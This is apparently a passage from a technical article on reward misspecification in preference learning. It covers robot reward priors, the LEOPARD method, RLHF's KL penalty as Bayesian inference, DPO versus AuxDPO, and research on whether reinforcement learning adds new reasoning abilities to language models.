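They derive this from a Gaussian prior centred on the given reward. Such a prior makes large corrections improbable but excludes none, so enough answers can justify any correction. In practice, they replace the Gaussian with a hard limit that keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at every step, which excludes some rewards entirely. Suppose the given reward is 3 for each step close to the person and 0 for each step far away. The correction can bring these no closer together than 2 and 1, so the robot will prefer to be close whatever the person answers.

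To guard against this, Cao and colleagues divide the given reward by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. This can miss a large error in a rare state. If the given reward is 10 in a state that makes up 1% of the robot's experience and 0 everywhere else, its standard deviation is just under 1, so it isn't divided. The rare state's reward is then still at least 8 higher than any other state's after any correction.

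The method worked well in the experiments. The button-pressing robot reached 100% success both with the same demonstration-derived reward and with a hand-written reward whose sign was reversed. The correction network receives the given reward as an input, so it can learn to reverse it. But the hand-written rewards were small enough for the correction to outweigh them, so this test doesn't show what happens when the limit on the correction prevents that. On a door-unlocking task, learning was slower with the reversed reward than with no prior.

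A plausible prior can also be worse than a crude one. GPT-5 wrote a reward function for a walking robot that gave half the maximum score for standing still at the right height. The preferences first had to cancel that incentive, and the robot learned more slowly than with a simple reward for staying upright.

### Training on both at once

LEOPARD, a method from Brown and colleagues, avoids separate training stages by training one network on demonstrations and preferences together. It treats each demonstration as better than anything the agent has done itself. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same result whether the data were used together or in stages, but a neural network trained in stages can forget what it learned in the first.

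The comparison between LEOPARD and the two-stage approach covered four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each. The table shows the final true reward, using the best training setting found for the two-stage approach.

| Task | Two stages, both kinds of data | LEOPARD, both kinds of data | Older method, demonstrations only | LEOPARD, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 1,540 | 5,650 | 1,790 | 5,020 |
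| Cliff Walking | 1 | 670 | 849 | 580 |
| Lunar Lander | −1,720 | −140 | −159 | −34 |
| Ant (walking) | −766 | 2,630 | 1,780 | 3,000 |

The agents that learned from both kinds of data received half as many demonstrations, with preferences making up the rest. With this mix, the older method did worse on all four tasks, and much worse on three. Having fewer demonstrations may explain part of the drop, but fine-tuning on preferences seems to have done more harm than good. LEOPARD did better with the mix on two tasks and worse on the other two.

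The simulated demonstrators had learned from the true reward, so they had no blind spots. LEOPARD's assumption could count against the true reward if the demonstrator were careless. In the cup example, suppose the person demonstrates a path 3 units from the laptop and 1 from themselves, and the robot later tries the reverse. LEOPARD assumes the demonstration is better. With β at 1, that preference has a probability of 12% under the true weights (1, 2) and 88% under weights that ignore the person, so it adds 2 nats of evidence for the weights that ignore the person. If the robot tries many such paths, the evidence from that one demonstration approaches 4 nats.

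### A prior over outputs

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, and then usually on written examples of good answers, which are a kind of demonstration. Next they often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then tune the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. If π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of producing output x, and π(x) is the tuned model's, the tuned model should maximise

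J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π follows in three steps.

1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the tuned model's outputs, so J(π) is the average of r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).
2. Since r(x) equals β ln exp(r(x)/β), this is −β times the average of ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, and define π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Then J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

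The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π\*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the likelihood, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

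The hypotheses in this version of Bayes' rule are outputs, though, and the reward function is fixed from the start, so the language model isn't inferring what people want. Its prior can exclude a good answer but not a reward function, because it assigns probabilities only to outputs.

The same arithmetic of exclusion still applies to language models. An output that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. If one output starts with a probability of one in a million and another with one half, the odds between them are 500,000 to 1. The rarer output needs a reward advantage of β × ln(500,000), or about 13β, to become equally likely. With β at 0.1, that is only 1.3 units of reward. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so exact zeros arise mainly from sampling settings that cut off the least likely words.

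*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a penalty on an agent's outcomes. The penalty becomes infinite if the agent can reach an outcome that has zero probability under the target distribution. One fix in the paper is to mix in a small share of a distribution that covers every outcome, much like a reserve prior.

Dropping the penalty would remove the prior from the formula. Korbak and colleagues show that the best model would then produce only the highest-reward output, or a few tied ones, however rare they were at the start. Any error in the reward model about which output is best would therefore decide what the model produces. The penalty reduces the effect of such errors, but not by much when β is small. With β at 0.1, overrating an answer by 1 unit multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

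### How a language model can still miss the true reward

A language model's reward model can exclude the true reward in the same ways as a robot's reward model. The starting language model can contribute to this because it often writes the answers that people compare. If it gives a certain kind of answer one time in a million, there is only about a 2% chance that 10,000 comparisons, which contain 20,000 answers, will include one of that kind. Without an example, the reward model has to estimate the value of such answers from other kinds of answers.

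Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also miss the true reward. In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses had true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and DPO could rank the best one last. They show that RLHF avoids this if its reward model is accurate. The language model has a single parameter, which sets the balance between the first and second responses, and RLHF needs only the difference between those two rewards to set it. DPO must also fit comparisons with the third response using the same parameter, which can push the parameter in the wrong direction.

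Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra number that can account for any part of the reward that the model can't express. A penalty limits how much these numbers affect the direction in which the model should move. In the example, the first two responses must therefore get the same extra number. Adding 2.5, 2.5 and 1 to the implied rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives exactly the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The true reward is now inside the set, so the second response ranks first even if most comparisons are between the first and third.

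Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but it doesn't prove that misspecification caused DPO's weaker result. Their guarantee also covers only small changes to the starting model and assumes that people's answers reflect the true reward.

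People who compare answers may all make the same mistakes. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets answers from M sources over K rounds, where each source's answer probabilities can deviate from the ideal by a total of ω. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their method's regret is at most √(K/M) + ω. Asking 100 people instead of one makes the first term ten times smaller but leaves ω unchanged. They prove that no method can avoid this dependence on ω in the worst case. Because the problem is in the feedback, even a prior that included the true reward wouldn't solve it.

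### Bayesian reward models

A reward model can also represent its own uncertainty. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train one that takes a few example preferences and a new pair of answers, and outputs a distribution over the probability that people prefer the first answer. Training pulls this distribution towards a uniform prior, under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the pull weakens as the number of examples grows. At one of the settings they tried, the ideal prediction for an answer that people did prefer is 67% with one example and 94% with 16, so the model should never become completely certain.

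Giving the model more examples raised its accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 60.5% to 70.8%. This could help when a prior excludes the true reward, because people can show the model a preference that was neglected in its original training, without retraining it.

The uniform prior offers less protection than it might seem to, because it is a prior over the answer to each comparison separately, not over reward functions. The same network scores every answer, so if it can't represent what the examples have in common, it will still misjudge new pairs. In the cup example, a model with no feature for distance from the person could still have a prior that allows any answer to every comparison.

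### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The reward is therefore known, so these studies are about outputs the model rarely produces rather than reward functions the prior excludes.

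If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimum predicts that training would raise the model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 96%. A success rate of one in a million would rise only to about 2%.

Real training may not get that far, because the model learns only from answers it produces. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how the learning signal disappears. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one.

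In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that current reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when each had many. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 very hard problems that a starting model had solved.

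Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion from a 1-billion-parameter model. Training raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on school mathematics from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues would have expected it to fall.

Other studies find that training does make new problems solvable. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the step-by-step solutions to some artificial problems exceeded the model's length limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. The starting model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after training it solved them reliably within 16. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary training made some problems solvable that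 the starting model had failed 256 times, but the model also lost the ability to solve others. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the number it could solve within 256 attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A problem that a model solves 0.1% of the time will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so repeated failure doesn't show that the probability is zero. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) explicitly distinguishes answers that are impossible from those that are too rare to observe. Training can make a rare answer common without making any impossible answer possible. This corresponds to near exclusion, where recovery is also possible because the initial probability is small but not zero.

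*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how recovery can happen even when the model never samples a full solution. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises this to 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The formula for the optimum omits this transfer between problems because it treats each output separately, while a neural network can apply what it learns on one problem to another.

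The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has therefore seems too strong as a general rule. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which longer training solved problems that the starting model couldn't, and concludes that the claim holds at most for the training methods and durations that researchers have tested. Much of the evidence for the claim comes from fairly short training of models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

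When a good output is too rare to sample, developers can train the model on examples of it. Cai and colleagues had a teacher write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, trained the model on these, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models, the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions give a language model outputs it was missing, much as new demonstrations of a neglected feature give a robot a reward it was missing.
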